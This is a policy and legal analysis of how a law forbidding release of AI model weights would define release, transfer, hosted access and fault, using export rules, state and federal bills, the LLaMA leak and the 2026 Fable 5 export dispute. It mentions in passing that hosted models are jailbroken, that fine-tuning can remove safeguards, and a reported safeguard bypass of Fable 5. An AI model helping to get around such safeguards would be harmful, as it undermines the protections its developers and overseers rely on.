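# Defining "release" in a law that forbids releasing AI model weights

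## Model weights and what a ban on releasing them must define

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers an AI model learns in training. The model's architecture is the plan by which a computer combines those numbers with an input. The weights and architecture together make up the working model, and anyone who has both can run it. The leading American laboratories have traditionally kept their weights private and sold access to models on their own servers (Vagle, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, 2026). Other developers, including several leading Chinese ones, publish their weights for anyone to download.

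A non-release mandate is a legal duty to keep a model's weights in authorized hands. Under such a law, a developer could still sell access to a model as an online service but could not give out its weights. The law is awkward to draft because weights are data, which people can copy, compress, retrain, or split among different parties. It has to specify which of the resulting files and actions it forbids.

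### What weights are and how people copy them

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, a computer runs the input through a long series of multiplications and additions, with the weights as multipliers, to calculate a probability for every possible token. Training starts from random weights. The developer's software feeds in an example, measures the prediction's error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The software repeats this over trillions of tokens. In a report required by a 2023 executive order, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications policy agency, describes weights as encoding what a model has learned. It adds that architecture, data and training procedure also affect performance.

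Lawmakers often gauge a model's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the developer used to train it. A common rule of thumb puts this at six operations per weight per training token. A hypothetical model, M, has 400 billion weights and took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. By that rule, its developer trained it on about 83 trillion tokens (2 × 10^26 divided by 6 × 400 billion).

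M's developer stores each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the weights take up 800 gigabytes (GB). They are stored in ordinary files as long arrays of numbers, usually split into pieces of a few gigabytes, alongside a small text file with the dimensions of the architecture and another that maps tokens to numbers. Copying the files takes no special skill, and the copy works exactly as the original does. The transfer takes under 11 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or about an hour and three quarters at one gigabit per second. Running M is harder because the weights alone would fill the memory of ten processors with 80 GB each. Many people could therefore keep a copy of M, but far fewer could run it at full precision.

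### Hosted access and publication

Hosted access means using a model through a website, an app or an API (an application programming interface, which lets one program call another) while the weights stay on the host's servers. The user sends a prompt and receives an output. The host can log the exchange, refuse a request, close an account, quickly tighten the safeguards or switch the model off.

Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses those powers over every downloaded copy. Users can then run the model on their own or rented machines without sharing data with the developer. They can also change the model. The methods NTIA lists include fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually with a small fraction of the original compute), quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits), pruning (removing weights) and merging several models into one.

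Some arrangements fall between open and closed. A developer may give a copy to one recipient, such as a vetted researcher, without publishing anything, or may release a model in stages. A model's status can also change while its weights stay the same. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, independent evaluators ranked it near the top of their tables while the weights were still unpublished. The company had promised to release them on July 27, according to Lawfare. Whether a model is "open-weight" therefore depends on what its developer has done by a given date, and a law that sorts models into open and closed has to specify that date.

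### Why forbid release, and what opponents say is lost

A legislator might forbid release because nobody can undo it. Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, can delete its copy, but people who already have the files can still share them. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. NTIA notes that users can also remove a model's safeguards through further training and then distribute the altered model. Hosted models can be misused too. Users "jailbreak" them with prompts that get around their restrictions, and some hosts sell fine-tuning that can weaken safeguards. The case for a ban therefore depends on how much risk publication adds, which NTIA found hard to measure before a release because most research is on models that are already out.

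Opponents answer that a ban would harm competition, privacy and research. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can host a published model, and that competition among hosts pushes the price toward the cost of computing. Hospitals and banks can run such a model without sending confidential data to anyone. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing the Chinese open models would be a serious problem for researchers, who can modify and study open weights more freely than a closed service.

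### A sample clause and its four gaps

The shortest statute that a drafter could propose might read:

> No developer shall release the weights of a covered model.

A covered model is one the mandate applies to, usually because of its training compute or its capabilities. If M is covered, the clause clearly forbids its developer from posting the 800 GB on a public website. For most other situations, the drafter still has to define the object, the act, the recipient and the fault.

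"The weights of M" might mean the developer's exact files, any file from which somebody could run M, or any model that descends from M. Under the narrowest definition, a developer could avoid the ban by slightly rounding every number in the files. Defining "covered" is no easier. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists three markers for large models in China's draft export controls of October 2026: 10^26 operations of training compute, two trillion parameters, and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. M has twice that compute but a fifth as many parameters. The controls would apply to M if one marker is enough but not if a model must meet all three, and press accounts of the draft don't make clear which is required.

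"Release" surely includes publishing the weights. It may include transferring them to a single recipient, and on a broad reading it may include hosted access, since the user benefits from the weights without receiving a copy. Governments have already treated hosted access differently. Chinese officials say that their draft does not cover access through APIs, websites and apps, whereas a US order of June 2026 treated access to a hosted model as an export. The interim Chinese rules also cover transactions that need not involve transferring a file. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company must register the sale of ownership abroad, a licence to a foreign user, and a change of the technology's owner or controller to a foreign entity, among other events.

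The law must also define who may receive a copy. If M's developer rents its servers, the cloud company's machines hold all 800 GB. Outside safety evaluators or a government agency may also need a copy. Read literally, the clause could forbid each of these arrangements. The law could avoid this by exempting custodians, meaning parties that hold the weights under certain conditions and have no right to pass them on. It would then have to specify those conditions and who is responsible when a custodian breaks them.

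The clause also sets no standard of fault. In March 2023, the weights of a language model that Meta had shared with approved researchers leaked online. Under the sample clause, one could argue either that Meta released the weights by sharing them or that only the leaker released them. The leaker was probably not a "developer", so the clause would not apply to them. A drafter must also choose whether to punish only deliberate release, to punish carelessness as well, or to hold a developer liable even for a theft that it took every reasonable step to prevent.

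Applied to M, these gaps produce a run of hard cases:

- a copy of M with each weight cut to 4 bits, which takes up 200 GB and gives slightly less exact answers, or a copy without some of the layers;
- a version of M that a hospital has fine-tuned on medical text, or a blend of M's weights with another model's;
- a smaller model that someone has trained on M's answers (distillation), which contains none of M's numbers;
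- an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes M's behaviour and is useless without M;
- a file with only the differences between M and an earlier model whose weights are already public;
- half of M's files, or a tenth of them to each of ten recipients;
- an API through which customers can fine-tune M on the developer's servers;
- a complete copy in the hands of a cloud company, an evaluator or an allied government.

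### The dispute of 2026

Limits on open weights became a political issue in Washington in July 2026, after Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models. Some officials reportedly wanted to restrict Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of sanctions on companies that had distilled American ones. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open weights. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that such scrutiny could let the largest companies write rules against their competitors.

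Twenty-five companies and organizations published a letter on July 24, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories granted that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. Google and OpenAI signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had not signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). PPC Land later counted 77 signatories.

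Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in a post on the company's website on July 27 that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about criminals. He also doubted the letter's claim that broad access favours defenders, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years. He asked instead for controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

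Mandatory testing is closer to a non-release mandate than the word "never" suggests, because a law that blocks publication of models that fail is a ban on releasing those models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, attacked the company's position on roughly this ground and warned that restrictions would leave the world's open software dependent on foreign models. A contributor to Tech Policy Press instead proposed outlawing open models that fail a safety assessment, with enforcement through Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. Such enforcement would work better against M, which few people can run without rented hardware, than against a model small enough to run on a laptop. Even this conditional ban needs all four definitions, because a developer whose model has failed will want to know whether it may publish a compressed or retrained version.

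The White House did not restrict open models. According to the sources behind Axios' *Scoop* (2026), its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and the White House does not plan to publish it. The same sources said that the text disclaims any restriction on open models "once they've been released". That phrase does not settle how officials should treat a model like Kimi K3 in the days before its weights come out. Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026) that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. By November the administration was considering whether to require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, but it had "stopped short" of restricting the Chinese developers, according to a Reuters report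 carried by the Hindustan Times.

### Whether any law forbids publication

As far as public sources show, no law in force in November 2026 outright forbids developers from publishing the weights of a general-purpose model. The US Commerce Department abandoned the January 2025 diffusion rule, which would have controlled exports of some weights, before anyone had to comply. A Senate draft, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), would let the federal government block unsafe models, but it is only a proposal. The Sanders-Casar bill against superintelligence is also a proposal and was still in committee according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

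Since October 16, 2026, China has required companies to register exports of the listed technologies beforehand, a duty that extends to open release. The prohibitions and licence requirements are still in draft. DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration to release models openly and license them for use abroad, according to a state-affiliated account quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Some developers may be withholding weights anyway. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

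The law closest to an outright ban is section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. "Thing" includes "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to cover a file of weights, but only if the weights were made or adapted for that purpose. The section was not in force when the Act received Royal Assent, and the official text still marked it as prospective in July 2026.

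Its drafters filled the gaps that the sample clause leaves. They defined the object by its purpose and named five prohibited acts. They exempted police work, the intelligence services and the communications regulator, and protected internet providers that only carry the data. A person who supplies the object has a defence if he proves that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Because the definition depends on purpose, M, a general-purpose model, would fall outside the offence until somebody adapted a copy for making such images.

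## Publishing, transferring and giving access

The sample clause forbids a developer to "release" weights. Existing laws on export licensing, product safety and transparency reports offer several verbs that could replace or define that word, but most of these verbs cover more than one of three different acts. Publishing weights lets anyone obtain a copy. Transferring them gives a copy to a particular recipient. Giving hosted access lets a user run the model without receiving a copy.

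Five cases bring out the differences:

- a download page that gives the weights to anyone who clicks to accept a licence forbidding redistribution;
- a private link that the developer sends to 50 researchers;
- an encrypted copy of the weights inside a phone app;
- a theft from a poorly secured server;
- a stranger who reposts weights that have already leaked.

### "Export", "release" and "published" in US export law

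The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting civilian goods, software and technology with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Section 734.13 first defines an export as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", so M's developer would export the weights by sending the 800 GB to a server in Toronto, even if it owned the server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is also an export, called a "deemed export", to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

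Section 734.15 defines "release" to cover inspection by a foreign person that reveals technology or source code, and oral or written exchanges of either. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access isn't one because it reveals nothing. On that reading, emailing 50 people a link to M's weights would release nothing until somebody opened it. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to the weights themselves is probably a release, though the government's June 2026 order on hosted models needed a wider reading of the term. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. If a court treated weights as object code, a developer could give M to a foreign employee in California without exporting it.

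By contrast, "published" technology falls outside the EAR altogether. Under the current *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The examples include open libraries, unlimited distribution at a conference, public websites, and subscriptions that anyone may buy. Charging for a file therefore doesn't prevent it from counting as published, but forbidding buyers to pass it on may.

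Using this definition in a non-release mandate would create a loophole. Export controls end once technology is published, so a company usually wants its technology to count as published, and a narrow definition keeps more technology under control. Under a mandate, the developer wants its model not to count as published. It could put M on an open website, add a licence against redistribution, and argue that it had not "published" anything. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* would widen the loophole. It describes a public website as one "with no access controls", so a download behind a free registration form might not count as published.

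Older export rules pose another problem because they exempted the act of publishing. Under an official set of questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), researchers needed no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal, because the rules did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". If the same logic applied to weights, M's developer might need a licence to send a copy to one colleague abroad but not to post it publicly. The January 2025 diffusion rule accepted that result by leaving published weights uncontrolled.

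### Supply, deployment and wide availability

The EU AI Act of 2024 uses terms from product law. "Making available on the market" means supplying an AI system or general-purpose model for distribution or use in the Union "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. "Placing on the market" is the first such supply. The Act's recitals list APIs, direct downloads and physical copies among the ways of placing a model on the market, so neither term distinguishes publication from hosted access. Article 53 does distinguish them, by relieving providers of some documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters "publicly available". The relief does not extend to models with systemic risk, a class that includes M because it is presumed to cover any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

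California's SB 53 regulates the developers of the largest models, and some of its duties apply when a developer deploys a model, which means making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving one customer API access or one person a copy of the files is enough. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, and later amended, had a similar definition but used the phrase "foreseeably available to one or more third parties". Neither state forbids deployment, but a developer that deploys a model has to meet safety and disclosure duties.

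S. 2938, a federal bill that would set up a testing programme for advanced AI, also defines "deploy" broadly. The definition, as reproduced by congress.wiki, covers releasing or selling a system, or giving access to it, outside the developer's custody, and expressly includes open-source release. This breadth makes sense for a testing law, since a dangerous model may need testing however it reaches its users. But a non-release mandate that banned "deployment" in this sense would outlaw the hosted service that it is supposed to allow. A draft federal statute by Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser, has separate terms for open-weights release, open-source release, hosted inference (running a model on a server for remote users) and distribution on users' devices. With these terms, a legislator could forbid open-weights release without forbidding hosted inference.

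The 2024 NTIA report dealt with models whose weights are "widely available", a phrase taken from the executive order that commissioned the report. It did not count access for vetted researchers as wide availability. In a comment quoted in the report, the code-hosting company GitHub argued that even a file on the open internet is obscure by default, and that wide availability depends on whether people discover it and share it on large platforms. This is a fair description of how files spread, but it would be awkward in a prohibition, because a developer who posted a model's weights on an unadvertised page would not know whether it had broken the law until other people found the page.

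The table shows how the main verbs apply to the five cases, assuming the law covers the model. Where a reading is disputed, the answer is based on the more natural one.

| Case | "Published" (EAR) | "Export" (EAR) | "Making available on the market" (EU) | "Deploy" (California) | "Widely available" (NTIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download behind a click-through licence | No, if the licence forbids redistribution | Yes, when someone abroad downloads it | Yes, if commercial | Yes | Probably |
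| Private link to 50 researchers | Only if the developer is preparing to publish | Yes, for recipients abroad who open it | Only if commercial | Yes, unless mainly for evaluation or development | No |
| Encrypted copy in a phone app | Probably not | Yes, for phones abroad | Yes, if commercial | Yes | Unclear |
| Theft from a server | Not until someone posts it | By the thief, if the copy leaves the country | No | No | Not until it spreads |
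| Stranger reposts a leak | Arguably yes | Not a controlled one, if already published | Only if commercial | Perhaps, but the duties fall on developers | Yes, if people find it |

A click-through licence does little to reduce the risk, because anyone can accept it and the developer can't see what happens to the file afterwards. NTIA noted that restrictions on use and redistribution can be hard to enforce. A law could therefore disregard licence terms and treat a download as public whenever anyone can get it by following a standard procedure. Having a person review each application restricts access if the reviewer turns some applicants away, but only delays it if the reviewer approves everyone.

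The phone app is harder to classify. Its maker intends to supply a service and encrypts the weights so that nobody can copy them out. But the phone has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a skilled owner may be able to read the key or the decrypted numbers from its memory. Every customer therefore has a complete copy, protected only by a technical barrier that may fail years later. M is too large to run on a phone, since it takes up 200 GB even at 4 bits per weight. A model with 8 billion weights would take up 4 GB at that precision. By the six-operations rule, its developer would have to train it on about 208 trillion tokens, two and a half times as many as M's developer used, to reach 10^25 operations. The phone case would therefore arise mainly under a law that defines covered models by their capabilities.

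A drafter could treat an app that contains encrypted weights as publication, because the public holds the files, or as hosted access, because the public can run the model but can't read the weights. The better test may be whether the customer's device ever holds what it needs to decrypt them. The exemption for hosted access is justified because the developer can withdraw the model or tighten its safeguards. If the device can decrypt the weights, the developer can no longer be sure of doing either on a phone that stays offline.

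### How many recipients make a publication

Sending M to one researcher is a transfer, and putting it on a public website is publication. The files are the same in both cases, and there is no obvious number of recipients at which a transfer becomes publication.

Export law has addressed the problem in two ways. An earlier wording, preserved in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 734.7 Published information and software*, counted information as published if it was available to "a community of persons interested in the subject matter", such as the scientists or engineers of one discipline, at a price no higher than the cost of reproduction and distribution. Fifty specialists might be everyone in a small discipline but only a tiny fraction of machine learning researchers. The present wording drops the reference to a community. It adds that a submission to researchers doing fundamental research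 counts as published if the author intends the material to become public once a journal or conference accepts it. Under the current eCFR text, then, sending the same link to the same 50 people could be publication if the developer plans to make the weights public when a paper is accepted, but only a transfer if the developer means to keep them private.

That result suits scholars, who need to circulate drafts without export licences. A ban on releasing model weights can't sensibly depend on the sender's plans in the same way, because recipients can copy the files regardless.

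The American government has also considered a numerical threshold. When NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024, it raised the possibility of defining wide availability by the level of distribution and gave 10,000 entities, a million entities and open publication as examples. A numerical threshold is easy to apply but also easy to avoid. If the limit were 10,000, a developer could stop at 9,999, and each recipient could pass the file to others. That limit is also far too high if the purpose is to prevent leaks. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights within a year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with ten recipients, about 39% with 50 and over 99% with 500. Real recipients differ in security and honesty, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small risks accumulate.

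These numbers are a reason not to define a safe harbour by headcount alone. A drafter could instead forbid both publication and unauthorized transfer, so that giving the weights to even one unauthorized recipient is a breach. The number of recipients would then affect only the penalty. Weights would count as published if the class of recipients is open. "Anyone who fills in the form" is an open class even if only 50 people have done so, whereas 50 named people are a closed class. The difficulty would be in specifying who is authorized to hold a copy and on what conditions.

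### What the two federal proposals of 2026 would forbid

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they write that no person or entity may "develop or deploy" artificial superintelligence. The summary defines superintelligence but does not define "develop" or "deploy". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, paraphrases the bill's text as banning "building or deploying". According to Tom's Guide, the prohibition also covers acquiring and distributing such systems.

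The extra verbs matter for weights because "distribute" clearly covers a stranger who reposts a file, whereas "deploy" may suggest putting a system into use. "Acquire" would also cover the person who downloads the file, whom none of the laws in the table covers. If a law banned only developing and deploying, someone who downloaded the weights and kept them on a disk would have a good argument that he had done neither.

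For systems below superintelligence, the bill would immediately pause work on those trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. M was trained with 20 times that many operations. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval "before public deployment", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also describes the approval as a condition of deployment.

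On these accounts, a company would need approval to launch a hosted model as well as to publish one. The bill is therefore wider than a non-release mandate, and it doesn't single out weights. How it applies to some cases is also open to dispute. If M's developer finished training before the pause began, posting the files might not count as "development". According to Stan, companies would need the department's charter after the pause to build or sell advanced AI. A website that only hosts other people's models and gives them away does neither, but the authorization to "develop or distribute" that Tom's Guide describes would apply to it.

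The sponsors' definition of superintelligence would affect published models more than hosted ones because it includes a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities at or above the human level across a broad range of tasks. A host can refuse to let customers modify its model, but once the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can try. The same weights might therefore fall outside the ban while on a locked server but within it once published, even though the definition doesn't mention publication. The bill's separate ban on systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions, would raise a similar question if users could add those characteristics after release.

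The other proposal is the Senate draft that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. It had no published text as of mid-September, when Stan summarized Reuters' account of it. The draft would let the government block the "release" of certain models judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and the reported terms do not define "release". The account lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models. These companies mainly offer their best models as hosted services, so a power to block only the publication of weights would rarely affect them. The word therefore probably includes launching a service. The draft would also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Depending on its wording,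 that duty of care might require them to protect weights from theft.

### Theft and the standard of fault

Suppose M's developer keeps a spare copy on a server behind an old, widely shared password. An engineer reports the weakness, but her manager does nothing. Two weeks later, a thief copies the files and posts them on a file-sharing network. The thief has clearly released M, but whether the developer is also liable depends on the standard of fault.

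If the law punishes only intentional release, prosecutors must show that a developer whose weights were stolen wanted them to get out. This rule would protect honest victims, but it would also protect a company that wanted to publish its weights and deliberately left them poorly secured, unless prosecutors found evidence of the plan in its internal messages.

Under a standard of knowing permission, the developer is liable if it knew that someone was taking or passing on the weights and let it happen. The EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" that something will occur, and it lets the authorities infer that awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. Under that definition, the engineer's report would be the central evidence. The developer could argue that the engineer had warned of a weak password, not of a probable theft.

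Under the Sanders-Casar bill, reckless violations would carry the heaviest personal penalties. Certain company decision-makers, and individuals with no tie to a company, could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide. American criminal law usually defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so a manager who ignored a report of a problem would risk conviction, but one who never heard of it probably would not.

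A negligence standard does not require proof of what anyone was thinking. The developer would be liable if a reasonably careful company would have changed the password, whether or not an engineer had complained. The standard distinguishes this theft from one in which a foreign intelligence service exploits a flaw unknown even to the software's maker. Courts would have to decide how much security is reasonable for an asset that states may want to steal, unless a regulator sets the requirements in advance.

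Under strict liability, the developer pays in both situations. Export law already works this way for civil penalties. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the government could impose them without proving that the exporter knew of the violation. The argument for strict liability is that the developer chose to create the file, controls its security and can buy insurance, while the public can do nothing to prevent a theft. A developer that had to pay for every theft might also keep fewer copies. But the rule punishes a company that took every sensible precaution, and it gives developers a reason to keep thefts secret. Secrecy would waste the hours after a theft, which are the best time to trace the copy and warn platforms where it might appear.

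Reporting duties are meant to provide warning of a theft of weights without first settling who is to blame. *The Frontier Act*, Representative Obernolte's House bill of July 2026, would class unauthorized access to weights, or their exfiltration (copying them out of the developer's systems), as a "critical safety incident". California's SB 53 uses the same term but counts such a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a law combined strict liability with mandatory reporting, developers would have to report the facts that convict them. Lower penalties for developers who report promptly would reduce this conflict.

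No standard of fault will help if the verb doesn't describe what happened. Under "No developer shall negligently release", M's developer could still reply that the thief released the weights and it did not. Section 734.15 of the EAR partly addresses this by requiring authorization for "any act causing the release" of technology to oneself or to another person. That wording covers the thief, who releases the weights to himself, but leaving a password unchanged is less clearly an "act" that causes a release. A drafter who wants to make developers answerable for poor security would do better to write a separate duty to secure the weights, with its own standard and penalties.

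### The LLaMA leak

These questions arose together when Meta's LLaMA models leaked in 2023. Meta announced the models in late February, in four sizes of up to 65 billion weights. It gave copies to researchers whose applications it approved case by case, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. Another user proposed adding the link to Meta's public code page, supposedly to save the company bandwidth. Meta defended its policy of sharing models with researchers and sent copyright notices against some copies, but the files kept circulating.

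In the terms used here, Meta transferred the weights and the unknown leaker published them. Under California's later definition, Meta would have deployed LLaMA when it first sent a copy to a researcher who wanted to use the model for something other than evaluating it. Meta would not have broken a ban on publication alone unless the ban also covered carelessness. Whether Meta was careless is debatable. It screened applicants and its licence restricted sharing, but it had no technical means of stopping recipients from passing the weights on. A leak was foreseeable with that many recipients, so Meta might have been responsible under New York's 2025 text, which uses the phrase "foreseeably available".

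The people who reposted the files had no contract with Meta, and most of them probably never knew who the leaker was. A law addressed to "developers", like the sample clause, wouldn't apply to them. A law addressed to "any person" would cover them all, from a student who shares a link to a website that serves thousands of downloads. According to the Sanders-Casar summary, the bill would penalize anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its prohibitions. That wording might cover a developer who arranged a leak through a friend, though it would still require proof of the arrangement.

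### Whether a ban should bind once a copy is public

In export law, publication generally ends control, and section 734.7 doesn't specify who must have made the technology available. Under that wording, a thief who posts controlled weights on a public website could end EAR control of them for everyone else. BIS might argue that an unlawful posting doesn't count, but the definition contains no such condition. In a non-release mandate, this rule would reward leaks, because one anonymous upload would end the prohibition and the developer could then publish the official version.

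The practical case for letting the ban lapse is nonetheless strong. NTIA observed that restrictions work best on models that are not yet widely available. After thousands of people have downloaded a file, one more copy adds little risk. Criminals would keep their copies, so a continued ban would mostly restrict people who obey the law, including researchers who want to study the leaked model or build defences against its misuse.

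How much a continuing ban could achieve depends on the size of the model. Within weeks of the leak, programmers were running the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion weights, on ordinary laptops, and no authority could have found all of those copies. Most people would have to rent hardware to run M. NTIA said that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests work. By GitHub's argument about obscurity, fewer people will come across the files if big platforms remove them, though determined searchers will still find them. According to Tom's Guide, the Sanders-Casar bill would go further and let its new department order dangerous systems to be disconnected, modified or rendered inoperative. Such an order could work against M in a data centre, but not against copies whose owners the department can't identify.

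Export law also continues to control two kinds of published material. The current eCFR text keeps some published encryption software under the EAR unless it meets further conditions. It also keeps control of files posted on the internet for making a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver, when they are "ready for insertion into a computer numerically controlled machine tool" or a similar machine such as a 3D printer. Publication can free a description of how the part works from control, but the file that a machine can execute stays controlled. Weights in a standard format resemble that file, because common software can load them and run the model without further work. A mandate could similarly let people discuss, describe and analyse a leaked model while forbidding them to distribute the working files.

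A continuing ban could treat different groups differently. It could bind the original developer permanently, so that the developer could not publish the weights even after a leak. Commercial hosts and large repositories could be required to remove the files once notified, so they would not have to recognize every leaked model themselves. For individuals who merely kept a copy, the law could impose no penalty, or it could excuse those who had no reason to suspect what they had, as section 72 of Britain's Crime and Policing Act does for suppliers. Even this lenient design would depend on determining whether a file on a repository is M, which is difficult once somebody has compressed or altered it.

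## Whether use through an API counts as a release

If "release" covered the use of a hosted model, a developer could comply with a non-release mandate only by keeping the model to itself, and the mandate would fail for the same reason as a ban on "deployment". The US Commerce Department applied export law in roughly this way in June 2026, when it required a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's models, although nobody had proposed to give those users the weights.

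### The letters on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 as a public hosted service on June 9, 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which went to a smaller group of customers, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. In the passage that News Times (2026) reproduced, he required a licence for any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any destination or any foreign person, expressly including deemed exports. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). His stated reason was that military intelligence services in China,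 Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

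The licence sentence does not mention access, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the letter as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening and left its older models running. In the statement, Anthropic criticised the government's evidence and procedure but did not dispute that access could be an export.

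The dispute was over a jailbreak. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports David Sacks's claims that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Neither side said that anyone had obtained the weights.

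Lutnick partly lifted the requirement on June 26. He wrote that there were now enough safeguards "to permit certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the model to the organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The exemption covered more than 100 American institutions, but it did not apply to Fable 5. This second letter is the clearest evidence of how Commerce read the law, because Lutnick permitted access by waiving the licence for an export.

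On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fortune (2026) reported on July 1 that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide. The company had added classifiers, programs that screen requests, to block more cybersecurity tasks. The classifiers also sent some routine coding requests to an older model. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have switched the models off in an evening or brought them back with tighter filters.

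In the meantime, one customer, Legion LegalTech, had sued the government in Washington on June 23. Legion is an American company that makes software for litigators, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It claimed that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) adds that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the EAR. Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) reported on July 7 that Legion dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order. The case ended without a ruling on whether using a hosted model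 is an export.

### The argument that access is a release

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Neither provision says that using a model is a way of exporting it. The commentary on the letter suggests an argument that would fill the gap:

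1. An AI model is "technology", which export law can control.
2. A reply from the model reveals some of that technology to the user.
3. A user who collects enough replies can train another model on them (distillation) and so carry off many of the original's abilities.
4. Letting a foreign person use the model therefore releases the technology to that person.

The conclusion needs the claim about technology and at least one of the claims about replies and distillation.

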